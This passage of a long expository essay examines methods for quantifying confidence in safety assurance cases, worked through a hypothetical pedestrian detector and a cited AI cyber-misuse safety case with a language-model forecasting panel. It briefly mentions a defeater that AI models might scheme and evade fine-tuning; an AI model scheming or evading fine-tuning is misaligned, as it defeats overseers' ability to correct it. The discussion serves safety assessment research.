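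Freedom from faults also supports claims about long periods of use. If software is fault-free with probability 0.9, the chance that it never fails is at least 0.9, however long it runs. A detector with a miss rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 has about 1 chance in 22,000 of detecting all of the next 100,000 pedestrians. Salako and Zhao say that software for autonomous vehicles cannot be expected to be fault-free because it relies on imperfect machine learning. An assessor has to argue for a low failure rate instead, and the detector's prior is already in that form.

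The source of the 0.9 is much less clear. Salako and Muhammad count the quality of the development process and the team's expertise as evidence for a prior, but leave open how best to turn such evidence into numbers. McDermid's objection therefore still matters, because nobody has shown that a given amount of rigor justifies 90% confidence in a miss rate of 1 in 10,000. The detector's supplier has vague requirements and no access records, so the assessor would struggle to defend even 0.5.

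At 1 in 1,000, the supplier can compensate with a few thousand more trials, but this is not an option for rarer failures. In Salako and Zhao's vehicle example, the target is one fatal event per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for human drivers in the United States. Testing for that rate would take about 300 million miles without a death, by the same calculation that gave 3,000 pedestrians. A strong prior could shorten the test, but the result would then depend mostly on the prior. Salako and Muhammad raise this difficulty for ultra-high reliability in general.

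A good failure-rate estimate can also stop being accurate when the conditions of use change. A detector that misses far more people on rainy nights may stay within its claimed failure rate in a dry town but exceed it in a wetter one.

Retraining is more disruptive, since the trials measured one particular set of weights. A milder version of this problem arises in conventional software when engineers repair a fault. Salako and Muhammad cite a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that keeping the failure on record and assuming the repair changed nothing is more conservative than restarting the count. With the uniform prior, supporting the claim about the next 46 demands then takes 9,229 demands in total instead of 4,602.

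That rule is cautious only if the repair didn't make the software worse. Retraining can alter every weight in the detector, so a network that has learned to detect wheelchair users may have become worse at detecting children. To count the old successes, the supplier needs a separate argument that the new network is no worse than the old one. Otherwise, it needs new trials. Salako and Zhao describe extensions of conservative Bayesian inference that use confidence in such a claim, both for replaced systems and for new environments. The supplier could support the claim for the detector by running both networks on images that neither team of developers has seen.

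### A reliability model for classifiers

An assessor can recalculate the detector's overall miss rate for a wetter town if she knows its miss rate in each condition and how often each condition occurs there. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, extend this idea to very small regions of possible inputs. Zhao, of the work on correlated tests, is one of the team. Their model estimates the probability that a trained classifier gets a random input from real use wrong, in four steps:

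1. Divide the possible inputs into cells, each small enough that everything in it should have the same correct label. The distance between known examples with different labels indicates how small.
2. Use data from operation to estimate how often a real input falls into each cell. These frequencies form the operational profile.
3. Sample inputs within each cell and count how often the classifier is wrong.
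4. Multiply each cell's error rate by its frequency and add the results, carrying the uncertainty of the estimates through to an upper bound.

Dong and colleagues first tried the model on points in a square, including a set from a Siemens Mobility challenge, for which they used 62,500 cells.

| Synthetic data | Ordinary test error | Estimated probability of error in use |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.49% |
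| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.52% |

They attribute the lower figures to the classifiers' robustness, meaning that small changes to an input rarely change the output. But the method assumes that the data represent real use. If the test points also represent real use, the ordinary test error already estimates the same probability, and something else must explain the gaps. For the Siemens data, the model's 97.5% upper bound is also 0.49%, far below the observed test error of 1.80%. That bound agrees with the published formula only if the column labeled as variance contains standard deviations. If it contains variances, the bound should be about 0.88%, still less than half the test error.

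One possible cause is how the model labels empty cells, which contain no known example. It samples inputs from the cell and treats the classifier's majority answer as correct. If the classifier gives the same wrong answer throughout the cell, the model counts the cell as free of errors. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption fails in regions where the classifier performs very badly, and suggest finding these regions or paying people to label them. For the pedestrian detector, images of wheelchair users could form such a region.

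Camera images have far too many possible cells to examine, so the team used a second neural network to compress each image into 8 or 16 numbers. They estimated the operational profile from the compressed data and tested only a random sample of cells. They applied this version to two standard image collections, a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment, and a real wheeled robot that recognizes five traffic signs.

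In each case, Dong and colleagues compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network. Adversarial training lowered the estimated probability of error for both image collections and for the underwater vehicle. For CIFAR-10, one of the image collections, it also raised the ordinary test error from 8.5% to 16.3%, so an assessor's choice of network would depend on which measure they used. For the wheeled robot, adversarial training lowered average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and Dong and colleagues warn that it can harm reliability when it reduces accuracy that much.

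They state the model's assumptions openly, and several would be difficult to defend for the pedestrian detector.

| Assumption | Difficulty for the detector |
|---|---|
| The data represent real use. | Suppliers often balance their data on purpose or film where it is convenient. |
| Every input in a small enough cell has the same correct label. | A distant child may occupy only a few pixels. |
| All inputs within a cell are equally likely. | Rain, glare and motion change images in patterns, unlike random pixel noise. |
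| The estimates for different cells are independent. | One gap in the training data can affect many cells. |
| For images, most of the uncertainty comes from sampling cells. | Wrong labels or a wrong operational profile would not widen the bound. |

Dong and colleagues concede that independence is hard to justify in practice, but doubt that any equally rigorous model for machine learning makes weaker assumptions. They develop the safety argument only for classification. A pedestrian detector must also locate people and report them in time, but they leave those functions to future work.

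The model might be most useful as a source for the prior. Dong and colleagues present it partly as a way to supply the prior knowledge that an earlier Bayesian method needed. If it estimated the detector's error rate to be well below 1 in 10,000, and the supplier could defend the assumptions, the assessor would have a reason to choose a prior nearer 0.9 than 0.5. She would then have to run the clean trials on new encounters, because using the same images for the prior and the test would count them twice. A supplier with poor records would gain little, since it couldn't show that its data represent real use.

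## Carrying confidence up to the top-level claim

The assessor now has a separate confidence for each of the detector's sub-claims, and the car maker wants one figure for the top-level claim. Suppose she is 95% confident in the verification sub-claim after a clean test, 98% confident in the requirements sub-claim, 97% in the data sub-claim and 98% in the deployment sub-claim. The argument needs all four sub-claims to be true together, so their average, 97%, is too high a figure for the top-level claim.

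### The product rule and the sum of doubts

For any two claims A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

If learning that A is true would not change her confidence in B, the last factor is simply P(B), and she can multiply the two confidences. When all four sub-claims are independent in this way, her confidence that all of them hold is

0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.885.

This is the product rule. The other common rule starts from doubt, which is 1 minus confidence. The four sub-claims fail to hold together if at least one is false. The probability of that can't exceed the sum of the four separate doubts, because the sum counts any case in which two sub-claims fail twice. Therefore

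P(all four true) ≥ 1 − (0.02 + 0.03 + 0.05 + 0.02) = 0.88.

The sum-of-doubts bound holds however the sub-claims depend on one another. It is exact when the doubts are mutually exclusive, meaning that no two sub-claims can be false at once. Barrett and colleagues mistakenly write that it is exact when the doubts are independent. Independent doubts sometimes coincide, so the product is 0.885 rather than 0.88.

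Neither figure accounts for doubt about the side-claim that nothing outside the four sub-claims could push the miss rate too high. If she is 98% confident in that side-claim, the figures drop to 0.867 and 0.86. The rest of the detector's figures are calculated as if the side-claim were certain, to keep the arithmetic short.

Both rules measure confidence that the whole argument holds, which can be lower than confidence in the top-level claim. The detector might miss fewer than 1 in 1,000 pedestrians even though some of its labels are wrong, so the top-level claim can be true when a sub-claim is false. Barrett and colleagues assume that the sub-claims are necessary as well as sufficient, which makes the two confidences equal. Without that assumption, the rules give lower limits on confidence in the top-level claim, and an assessor needs a reason from outside the argument to assign a higher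 figure.

With the possibly leaked test, her confidence in the verification sub-claim is only 0.757, which lowers the product to 0.705 and the bound to 0.687. A clean test would recover most of that loss, but the car maker wants 95%. The other three sub-claims have a product of 0.93, so even perfect verification would fall short, and the supplier has to improve more than its testing.

### Shared causes

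If she doesn't know how the sub-claims depend on one another, she can still give a range for the probability that all four are true. The upper limit is the probability of the weakest sub-claim, and the lower limit is 1 minus the sum of the doubts. For the detector the range is 0.88 to 0.95, or 0.687 to 0.757 with the leaked test. In their 2020 manifesto, Bloomfield and Rushby call confidence a "weakest link" phenomenon. That is true of the upper limit, but several small doubts can still add up to more than the doubt about the weakest sub-claim.

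Now suppose that the doubts about requirements, data and verification have a shared cause, the supplier's vague definition of a pedestrian. Her 2% doubt about the requirements is then already part of her 3% doubt about the data and her 5% doubt about verification. If the requirements are sound, her confidence in the data is 0.97 / 0.98, or 0.990, and her confidence in verification is 0.95 / 0.98, or 0.969. Treating the remaining doubts as independent, she gets

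0.98 × 0.990 × 0.969 × 0.98 = 0.92.

This is higher than the 0.885 from the product rule, which counts the same doubt three times. The argument needs every sub-claim, so three failing together do no more harm than one failing alone. Shared causes would lower confidence if the sub-claims were backups for one another.

The combined confidence can be too high if the separate figures rest on the same unchecked assumption. An assessor may assume that the labelers had proper instructions, both when she reviews the data and when she reviews the test. If there is a 5% chance that they didn't, and neither figure includes it, her real confidence is 0.95 × 0.885, or about 0.84, which is below the 0.88 that the bound seemed to guarantee. The bound is sound, but the confidences she put into it were conditional on good instructions. Before combining the figures, she should list the practices that several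 sub-claims rely on and check that each figure allows for their failure.

Doubts can also be negatively correlated. A supplier with a fixed budget might have paid for either careful labeling or a thorough test, but not both. Good labels would then be a reason to suspect the test, and the true confidence in the top-level claim would be lower than the product of the individual confidences, closer to the sum-of-doubts bound.

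### How much each component must carry

Barrett and colleagues tried both rules on a small part of a safety case about the misuse of an AI model for cyberattacks. The claim was that at most 7 days would pass between a novel AI-enabled attack and the developer taking the model offline. Three sub-claims supported it:

- Monitoring detects every novel attack within 1 day.
- The developer updates the safety case within 5 days of a detection.
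- The developer takes the model offline within 1 day of the top-level safety claim becoming false.

For illustration, they assigned these three sub-claims probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8, given their evidence. Each sub-claim also had a side-claim, and another side-claim covered the step from the three sub-claims to the parent claim. The product rule gave a confidence of about 0.2. The doubts added up to more than 1, so the other rule gave a lower bound of 0, which is true of any claim.

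They then worked backward. To reach 95% for the parent claim, with equal confidence in all seven components, each component needs

0.95^(1/7) = 0.9927

by the product rule, or 1 − 0.05/7 = 0.9929 by the sum of doubts. Both round to 99.3%. One component concerns whether executives would really shut down a profitable product within a day, and it is hard to see what evidence could make anyone 99.3% sure of that. Barrett and colleagues expect the difficulty to grow for a full case, of which this was only a fragment.

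A claim that needs 95% confidence can have at most 5 percentage points of doubt in total. The detector has four sub-claims and a side-claim, so each can have 1 point of doubt on average. In an argument with 100 components, each could have only a twentieth of a point on average. When doubts are this small, the two rules give nearly the same answer, so disputes about independence hardly affect it. Those disputes matter far more when the argument is weak, but then the assessor should probably reject it under either rule.

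### Matching the formula to the argument

In their 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending either rule for general use. Both rules give very low confidence in the top-level claim of a large argument, and neither depends much on why the argument's builders split a claim into sub-claims. Bloomfield and Rushby propose choosing the formula according to the reason for the split. Their example has three sub-claims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8.

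| Relation between the sub-claims | Calculation | Confidence in the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Sum of doubts | At least 0.55 |
| Independent, all needed | Product | 0.612 |
| Each builds on the one before | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 |
| Each covers a separate share of the concerns | Average weighted 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.865 |

They also have a formula for alternative lines of argument that support the same claim, which gives a much higher figure.

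In the third row, 0.89 is the confidence in the second sub-claim if the first is true, and 0.95 is the confidence in the third if the first two are true. Bloomfield and Rushby place the cyber-misuse fragment in this row. Updating the safety case within 5 days of a detection presupposes a detection, so they read the original estimates as conditional. The product is therefore exact for that example, and its low value is not due to a false assumption of independence.

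The weighted average needs more caution because it can overstate confidence in the parent claim. It has been applied to a case split by hazard, in which 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from another alone and 10% from everything else. Confidences of 90%, 95% and 80% then average to 90.5%. But if the parent claim is that the engineers have controlled all the hazards, it is true only if all three parts are true, so its probability can't exceed the lowest of the three, 80%.

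Bloomfield and Rushby justify the average by imagining a set of possible scenarios, each of which determines whether the parent claim is true, and dividing the set into separate parts. That works if the actual scenario will fall into exactly one part, but a car will be driven both by day and at night. If the assessor is 95% confident that the detector meets its limit by day but only 60% confident that it does so at night, she can be at most 60% confident that it does both, however few people walk at night, whereas an average would give a higher figure.

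### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network lets her state the dependencies explicitly. She draws a node for each uncertain matter and an arrow wherever one affects another. She gives each node without incoming arrows a probability, and every other node a table with its probability for each combination of values of the nodes that point to it. Software then calculates the overall probabilities of the nodes that have tables.

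The detector's shared cause can be modeled as a very small network, with arrows from the requirements node to the data and verification nodes. The network gives the same 0.92 as before, but it also shows how evidence about one sub-claim changes confidence in the others. Suppose an audit shows that the data sub-claim is false. Two-thirds of her doubt about the data came from the requirements (0.02 of 0.03), so her confidence in the requirements falls from 0.98 to 0.33, and her confidence in verification falls from 0.95 to 0.32. Under the product rule she would have left both unchanged, even though the audit result is evidence against both.

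The drawback is the number of judgments required. A yes-or-no node with four others feeding into it needs a table of 16 probabilities, one for each combination of their values. For the detector's top-level claim, one entry would be the chance that the miss rate is low enough if the data sub-claim is false and the others are true. Nobody has good statistics for that. Engineers can reduce the work with formulas that fill in a table from a few numbers, but this requires further assumptions.

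Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using networks only for steps whose sub-claims have complicated dependencies. No automatic procedure can turn an assurance argument into a network, because the argument doesn't contain the dependencies. A person has to identify them, and this may be the most useful part of the exercise. An assessor deciding whether to draw an arrow from requirements to verification is less likely to overlook a vague definition of a pedestrian.

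### Disbelief and ignorance

A single probability can't show how much evidence it is based on. An assessor who has found equally strong evidence for and against a claim might say 50%, and so might one who has found no evidence. Only the first has reasons to disbelieve the claim, and the two need different things from the supplier.

Dempster-Shafer theory separates disbelief from ignorance. The assessor divides a total of 1 among "true", "false" and "could be either". Belief is the share assigned to "true", and plausibility is that share plus the share assigned to "could be either". The difference between them is the assessor's ignorance.

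If she were sure the test had not leaked, she would assign 0.95 to the verification sub-claim being true and 0.05 to its being false. Because it may have leaked, she trusts it only 70%, so she multiplies both numbers by 0.7 and assigns the remaining 0.3 to ignorance, meaning the sub-claim could be either. This leaves 0.665 for true and 0.035 for false. Her belief is therefore 0.665 and her plausibility 0.965, and the earlier 0.757 lies between them.

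If the sub-claims are independent, she can multiply their beliefs to get the belief that all are true, and multiply their plausibilities to get the plausibility. If her figures for the other three sub-claims contain no ignorance, she multiplies the remaining sub-claim's belief and plausibility by their product, 0.93. The argument as a whole then has a belief of 0.62 and a plausibility of 0.90, so it would miss the 95% target even if she counted all her ignorance in the supplier's favor.

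Subjective logic is a related system with rules for calculating with such opinions. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, use it for a component that detects traffic cones. An opinion consists of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1, and a base rate a, the probability to assume in the absence of evidence. With r observations in favor of a claim and s against it,

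b = r / (r + s + W), d = s / (r + s + W), u = W / (r + s + W).

The weight W sets how quickly uncertainty shrinks as evidence accumulates. It is usually 2 for yes-or-no claims. The corresponding single probability is b + a × u.

Suppose experts relabel 20 of the detector's images and agree with the original label on 18. With W = 2 and a base rate of 0.5, the opinion that a label is correct is

b = 18/22 = 0.82, d = 2/22 = 0.09, u = 2/22 = 0.09,

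and the single probability is 0.86. If they relabel 1,000 images and agree on 900, b is 0.898, d is 0.100, u is 0.002, and the single probability is 0.90. The two probabilities are close, but after the small sample the sensible next step is to check more labels, whereas after the large one it is to correct them.

People using this notation can still confuse a rate with confidence in a claim about the rate. The cone detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, from which Herd and Heinemann calculate a belief of 0.956 and an uncertainty of 0.0008. They attach this opinion to a claim about the model's performance, after adding some uncertainty because the dataset might be poor. But 0.956 is essentially the share of cones detected. A standard calculation from the same counts, starting with all rates equally likely, gives about 93% confidence that the detector finds at least 95% of cones and close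 to zero confidence that it finds at least 97%. The opinion is the same for both claims, so it can't be the confidence in either.

Herd and Heinemann also update opinions while the system is in use. Periods without violations of a safety threshold gradually strengthen a claim, and a violation immediately moves some belief to disbelief. They acknowledge departing from Bayes' rule because they want a prompt reaction to danger. This method may make a good alarm, but the figure after a violation reflects the penalty they chose and is no longer a probability derived from the evidence.

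The methods differ most in what they ask of the assessor.

| Method | What the assessor must supply |
|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | A confidence for each sub-claim and side-claim |
| Product rule | The same, plus a reason to think them independent |
| Bayesian network | A probability for each starting node, and a full table for every node that depends on others |
| Dempster-Shafer theory | Belief, disbelief and ignorance for each item of evidence, and a reason to treat the items as independent |
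| Subjective logic | Counts or judgments for and against each claim, a base rate and a weight W |

### Language models as a panel of experts

All these methods need figures for the leaf claims, and some of those claims are forecasts that no test can settle. The Delphi method is an established way to obtain forecasts. Experts give estimates, see a summary of the panel's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Barrett and colleagues replaced the experts with 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and assigned each instance one of 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst. The process stopped when the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds.

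Barrett and colleagues first tried the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended and since resolved. They report that the panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasters, meaning that its stated probabilities matched the observed frequencies more closely, even though the forecasters had more recent information. The panel also tended to disagree more on questions it got wrong, though this result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

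They then asked it how likely each of eight defeaters of the cyber-misuse case was to be sustained. The estimates were between 62% and 73% for seven of them, and 19% for the eighth, which was that models might scheme and evade fine-tuning. Over ten runs of the whole procedure, the standard deviations were only 4 to 7 percentage points.

Barrett and colleagues count this consistency as a benefit, but it is weak evidence of accuracy because fifty copies of one model share the same training and blind spots, even in different roles. Seven different doubts all received answers near two-thirds. The doubts could be about equally serious, or the model could give similar answers whenever it has little relevant information. Good calibration wouldn't rule out the second explanation, because a forecaster who always states the average frequency is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help distinguish one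 doubt from another. The Metaculus questions had known answers, but nobody has scored the panel on defeaters.

If one accepts these figures, the most probable defeater has a 73% chance of being sustained, so the chance that none of the eight is sustained is at most 27%, however they depend on one another. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to remove or reduce most of these doubts before relying on such a case.

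### The NASA critique

The most thorough critique of quantified confidence is *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, by the NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016). They examined 12 published techniques, of which five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or a relative of it, and one used weighted averages. Most of the proposals came with a single worked example and a plausible result. Graydon and Holloway altered those examples, keeping the original weights and formulas where they could, and found implausible results for nine of the techniques. They had no suitable example to alter for the other three.

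In one case, researchers extended a safety argument to cover 21 hazards. They used a technique based on Dempster-Shafer theory that scores each item of evidence for sufficiency, insufficiency and uncertainty. With good evidence for every hazard, the main safety claim had a sufficiency of 0.801. They then made the evidence for one hazard much worse, cutting its sufficiency from 0.8 to 0.05 and raising its insufficiency to 0.9. The main claim's sufficiency fell only to 0.765, and the argument was still acceptable by the technique's standard, because 20 well-supported claims masked strong evidence that one hazard remained.

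Next, they merged 19 of the well-supported hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence. The sufficiency of the main claim dropped to 0.079, and the argument became unacceptable.

A Bayesian network produced an equally strange result. In the original example, the network gave about 89% confidence that a system was safe. When Graydon and Holloway set the confidence that engineers had found all the hazards to 99.9%, the result was 90.0%. When they set that confidence to 0.1%, the result was still 86.4%. Someone can therefore fill in a network's tables in a way that makes a vital premise almost irrelevant, and a reader who sees only the final 90% would not know. Graydon and Holloway accept that this does not refute Bayes' rule.

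Simple limits catch the first error. If the evidence against one hazard claim is 0.9, the claim that all hazards are controlled can't have a plausibility above 0.1, whatever the values for the other 20. The product rule and the sum of doubts stay within that limit, but averages can exceed it. Bloomfield and Rushby say that their 2025 method is immune to these counterexamples. It has an important safeguard, which is to assess whether an argument is logically sound before calculating anything. An argument with failed evidence for one hazard should therefore be rejected before the calculation. However, the protection comes from that review. With 21 equally weighted hazards, a drop from 0.8 to 0.05 in one of them lowers an average by 0.036, the same drop that Graydon and Holloway found.

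### Why thorough cases score lower

The product rule and the sum of doubts have the opposite fault. Each added claim that is at all doubtful lowers confidence in the top-level claim, so a more thorough case tends to score worse than a sketchy one, as Barrett and colleagues complain. The detector's supplier could raise the product from 0.885 to 0.903 just by deleting the deployment sub-claim.

Bloomfield and Rushby's earlier remedy was to let assessors raise a confidence figure by hand when an argument proceeds in small, well-justified steps. Barrett and colleagues object that such adjustments are subjective and make different assessments hard to compare. A better answer is to correct the side-claim, whose undeserved score made the shorter case look better. Once the deployment sub-claim is removed, the side-claim that nothing else could push the miss rate too high has to cover deployment as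 well, so confidence in it should fall from 1 to 0.98, which brings the product back to 0.885.

The same reasoning applies when an assessor splits a claim. If she divides the data sub-claim, held at 0.97, into one part about the choice of images and another about their labels, the two parts together still deserve 0.97. Each alone deserves more, about 0.985 if they are independent. If she gives both parts 0.97 out of habit, their product is 0.94, and splitting the claim has lowered her confidence by 3 points. People probably do this often, since few can feel the difference between 97% and 98.5%. The complaint that thorough cases score lower is therefore a fair criticism of how people use the rules, though the mathematics doesn't require that result.

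### Whether to use numbers at all

Graydon and Holloway's main point holds even if any one formula is fixed. People who propose a technique have to show that typical analysts get trustworthy results with it, and hardly anyone had tried. They found one experiment, in which 31 master's students assessed small arguments on a five-point scale. The students' judgments differed from the technique's results by 0.66 to 1.10 points, about as much as they differed from their own earlier judgments. This is mildly encouraging, but the researchers had used the same answers to set up the technique. Graydon and Holloway also found a survey in which 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that another technique would make assessments more accurate, but the experts had watched a presentation about it and had no data on its accuracy.

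Defenders of quantification reply that words mislead too. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion. They concede that numbers were the problem before the Challenger disaster, when managers relied on calculated risks while engineers worried about seals in cold weather. Graydon and Holloway had anticipated part of this reply, arguing that an unproven number can be riskier than an unproven verbal judgment because readers trust its apparent precision.

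The two sides disagree less about practice than about principle. According to *CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, a set of slides about an assurance project at SRI, Rushby's institute, probabilistic doubt should play no part in overall decisions. Assessors use it to find the weak parts of an argument and to compare arguments for different integrity levels. Barrett and colleagues found reliable figures very hard to obtain, but thought that trying to produce them improved the case. The detector supports this modest view. No one should approve it because a multiplication gave 0.95, but the calculations showed that perfect verification wouldn't be enough and that three separate doubts came from one vague definition.

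People who build real assurance cases seem to have reached a similar position. In a 2024 study, researchers interviewed 19 practitioners about how they gain confidence in their cases. Most relied on peer review, checklists and searching for defeaters. They preferred qualitative methods, and their reservations about the alternatives included the extra work, the lack of guidance and doubts about whether the results could be trusted. The sample is too small to show how common these views are, and a preference for peer review is not evidence that reviewers judge correctly.

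Graydon and Holloway suggest tests that could apply to reviewers as well as to formulas. Different assessors should reach similar results for the same argument, and different acceptable arguments for the same system should score alike. A method that always reported medium confidence would pass both tests, so systems with low scores should also go on to have more accidents. That is hard to check because accidents are rare and companies usually keep their safety cases confidential.

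## Repairing a gap, adding other evidence or claiming less

With the possibly leaked test, the detector's safety argument gives about 70% confidence, but the car maker wants 95%. The supplier can repair the weak evidence, add other evidence for the claim, claim something easier to prove, or release the detector cautiously and learn from its use.

| Option | Main cost | Limit | Sign that it isn't working |
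|---|---|---|---|
| Redo the work or retest | New images, labels and staff time | A test can't correct the requirement it is scored against | Several failed attempts before the reported pass |
| Second line of argument | Another team, method and dataset | Flaws common to both lines remain | The second line could hardly have failed |
| Narrower conditions | A less useful product | The car must recognize when it leaves the conditions | Nobody measures how often that happens |
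| Backup or safeguard | Extra hardware and false alarms | It has failures of its own | It fails on the same people as the detector |
| Learning in use | Exposure of the public | It covers only failures that the monitor can detect | The monitor has never raised an alarm |

### Repairing the evidence

The most direct repair is a new test. Suppose the car maker films new streets, hires a different company to label the images and keeps the images from the supplier. An inadequate detector would pass this test with probability 0.05, the same probability as for the original test if there had been no leak. The assessor's confidence in the verification sub-claim was 0.757, or odds of 3.1 to 1. A pass multiplies those odds by 19, which raises her confidence to 0.983 and the product for the four sub-claims from 0.705 to 0.916.

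This works only if the new test's errors are independent of the first one's. Suppose that 1 in 5 of the inadequate detectors that passed the first test did so because its labels left out wheelchair users. If the new labelers follow the same vague instructions, those detectors will pass again about as often as adequate ones. The chance that an inadequate detector passes the second test is then

0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.23,

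and her confidence reaches only 0.93.

A pass is also weaker evidence when the supplier has made several attempts. An inadequate detector has a 23% chance of passing at least one of five clean tests, so if the supplier reports only the successful attempt, the pass has a likelihood ratio of about 4 instead of 19. The assessor should ask for every result, including the failures.

An audit of the existing labels costs less than a new test, but it has to be large. If experts check 1,000 random labels and find no errors, they can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3 in 1,000, which is three times the detector's claimed miss rate. In their stop-sign example, Kläs and colleagues add the label error rate to the measured failure rate, on the pessimistic assumption that every wrong label hides a failure. To meet its target, the component must fail on fewer than 149 of 100,000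 images if the labels are perfect, and on fewer than 64 if the label error rate is 0.001. For the pedestrian detector, that label error rate would equal the claimed miss rate of 1 in 1,000, so no test score could support the claim without a less pessimistic assumption.

The supplier can also try to reconstruct missing records. People who do this know which conclusion they need, so the assessor should ask how likely each item would be if the original work had been careless. An old invoice from a second labeling company is unlikely to exist if nobody labeled the images twice. A statement signed by the team leader last week is almost as likely if the work was careless as if it was careful, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

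Later testing can't make up for some defects. If the requirement leaves out wheelchair users, a test that follows the requirement will leave them out too, however many images it contains. A new test can't recover lost training records, so engineers who need to trace future failures may have to retrain the network with proper records. Tests before release also can't demonstrate very low failure rates or cover hazards that nobody has thought of.

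### Adding a second line of argument

Each of the detector's four sub-claims covers part of the argument, and all four are needed. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) calls such an argument complementary and contrasts it with an alternative argument, in which each item supports the claim separately. An argument with two or more alternative lines is called multi-legged.

*On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) describes several ways engineers have combined separate arguments, or legs, to support the same claim. A British defense standard suggested pairing a logical proof with statistical tests. The safety case for Sizewell B's protection software used two legs, and a civil aviation guideline paired a complex leg with a deliberately simple one. Sometimes the legs use the same evidence and differ only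 in who analyzes it.

Adding a leg is useful because more evidence of the same kind eventually stops reducing doubt. Suppose a test leaves an assessor with 1% doubt about a claim if the test's assumptions hold, and she has 1% doubt about those assumptions. If she cautiously counts the claim as false whenever the assumptions fail, her total doubt is about 2%. More trials can reduce the doubt left by the test, but not her doubt about its assumptions.

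Bloomfield and Littlewood also work through a case in which both doubts are 10%. One leg leaves a total doubt of 19%. A second leg of the same quality reduces this to 10.9% if the two sets of assumptions fail independently, which gives a 1% chance that both fail. If that chance is 5%, the total doubt is 14.5%, and if they always fail together, it stays at 19%. The paper derives these figures for a case in which the two sets of assumptions are never both true, which is impossible with only 10% doubt in each, but the figures still hold because the same formula applies if two sound legs receive no more credit than one.

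Suppose the repaired argument for the detector leaves a doubt of about 0.1. The car maker also runs track trials and argues directly from them to the top-level claim, again with a doubt of 0.1. If we count the claim as false only when both arguments fail, and they fail independently, the remaining doubt is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

Now suppose that half of each leg's doubt comes from one process flaw, such as the supplier's vague definition of a pedestrian, which the car maker copied when planning its trials. The flaw has probability 0.05. Without it, each leg fails with probability 0.05 / 0.95, or 0.0526, so the remaining doubt is

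0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526² = 0.053.

That is more than five times the independent figure, and it leaves confidence in the argument just short of 95%. Even perfect additional trials would leave a doubt of 0.05 if they used the same definition, so the money would be better spent on the definition.

Multiplying doubts can also count the assessor's prior confidence twice. If she was 85% confident in the detector before seeing either leg, and each leg alone would raise her confidence to 90%, Bayes' rule gives about 93.5% for both together, even when their errors are independent. Multiplying the two 10% doubts would leave a doubt of 1%, or 99% confidence.

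Making two legs of an argument truly different is difficult. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite a study of physical constants, such as the speed of light, which found that physicists overestimated the accuracy of their measurements for more than a century, even though researchers worldwide checked one another's work. Designers can choose legs with different weaknesses, but Bloomfield and Littlewood expect each leg to need more evidence because it can assume less.

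The legs of an argument may also cover different conditions. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns against pooling evidence without considering dependence, common causes of failure and mismatched limits of validity. For example, dry-weather track trials are only a partial second leg for a claim that also covers rain.

### When good news lowers confidence

*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) uses a Bayesian network to model a two-legged argument that software fails on at most 1 in 1,000 demands. One leg is testing, in which the software passes thousands of tests judged by an oracle, and the other is verification, in which engineers verify the software against its specification.

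The oracle and the specification may both be wrong, and an error in one may make an error in the other more likely. Littlewood and Wright assume pessimistically that software passes every test if the oracle is wrong and always passes verification if the specification is wrong. They solve their model algebraically because the causes of a surprising result might be hard to see in a purely numerical analysis.

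An argument with two legs of evidence leaves much more doubt if both legs tend to be wrong together. In one example, the software passes 4,602 tests and a verification that makes no mistakes if the specification is right. The specification has a 20% chance of being wrong. The doubt left in the claim is 0.02% if the test oracle is always right when the specification is wrong, but 9.8% if the oracle is always wrong in those cases. In another example, each leg alone leaves 12% doubt. Using both usefully reduces this to 4.5%, but multiplying the two doubts as if they were independent would give 1.4%.

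Passing every test can lower confidence in a claim. In one case, confidence falls from 99.6% to 66.8% after 17,921 tests without a failure. The chosen prior beliefs imply that even software with a correct specification would fail about 7 times in that many tests, so a perfect record raises the probability that the oracle is wrong from 0.6% to 47%. Confidence in the software falls too, because the model links a wrong oracle to a wrong specification and a wrong specification to poor software.

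A second leg can also damage an argument even though it would have helped on its own. Littlewood and Wright found this example:

| | No tests | 10,006 tests without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| No verification | 80.0% | 99.96% |
| Successful verification | 96.6% | 96.7% |

In this example, adding a successful verification after the tests lowers confidence from 99.96% to 96.7%. The software has only about a 1% chance of being perfect even if its specification is right, so verification against a correct specification would nearly always fail. Success therefore raises the probability that the specification is wrong from 0.04% to 3.7%. If the specification is wrong, the test oracle is usually wrong too here, which makes the test results worthless.

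Something similar could happen with the detector. Suppose a second company checks 10,000 of the supplier's labels and reports no disagreements. Experts would normally disagree about some distant or half-hidden people, so the result suggests that the second company copied the labels or used the supplier's narrow definition.

Littlewood and Wright don't claim that real experts hold beliefs like these, and they concede that some of the numbers look unrealistic. Their pessimistic assumptions may also exaggerate the effect. They found no case in which adding clean tests to a successful verification lowered confidence, provided the tests would have raised it on their own, but in one case the tests raised confidence by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. The examples are still a good reason to ask, before adding a second leg, how likely that leg would be to succeed if the first were wrong.

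### Narrowing the claim

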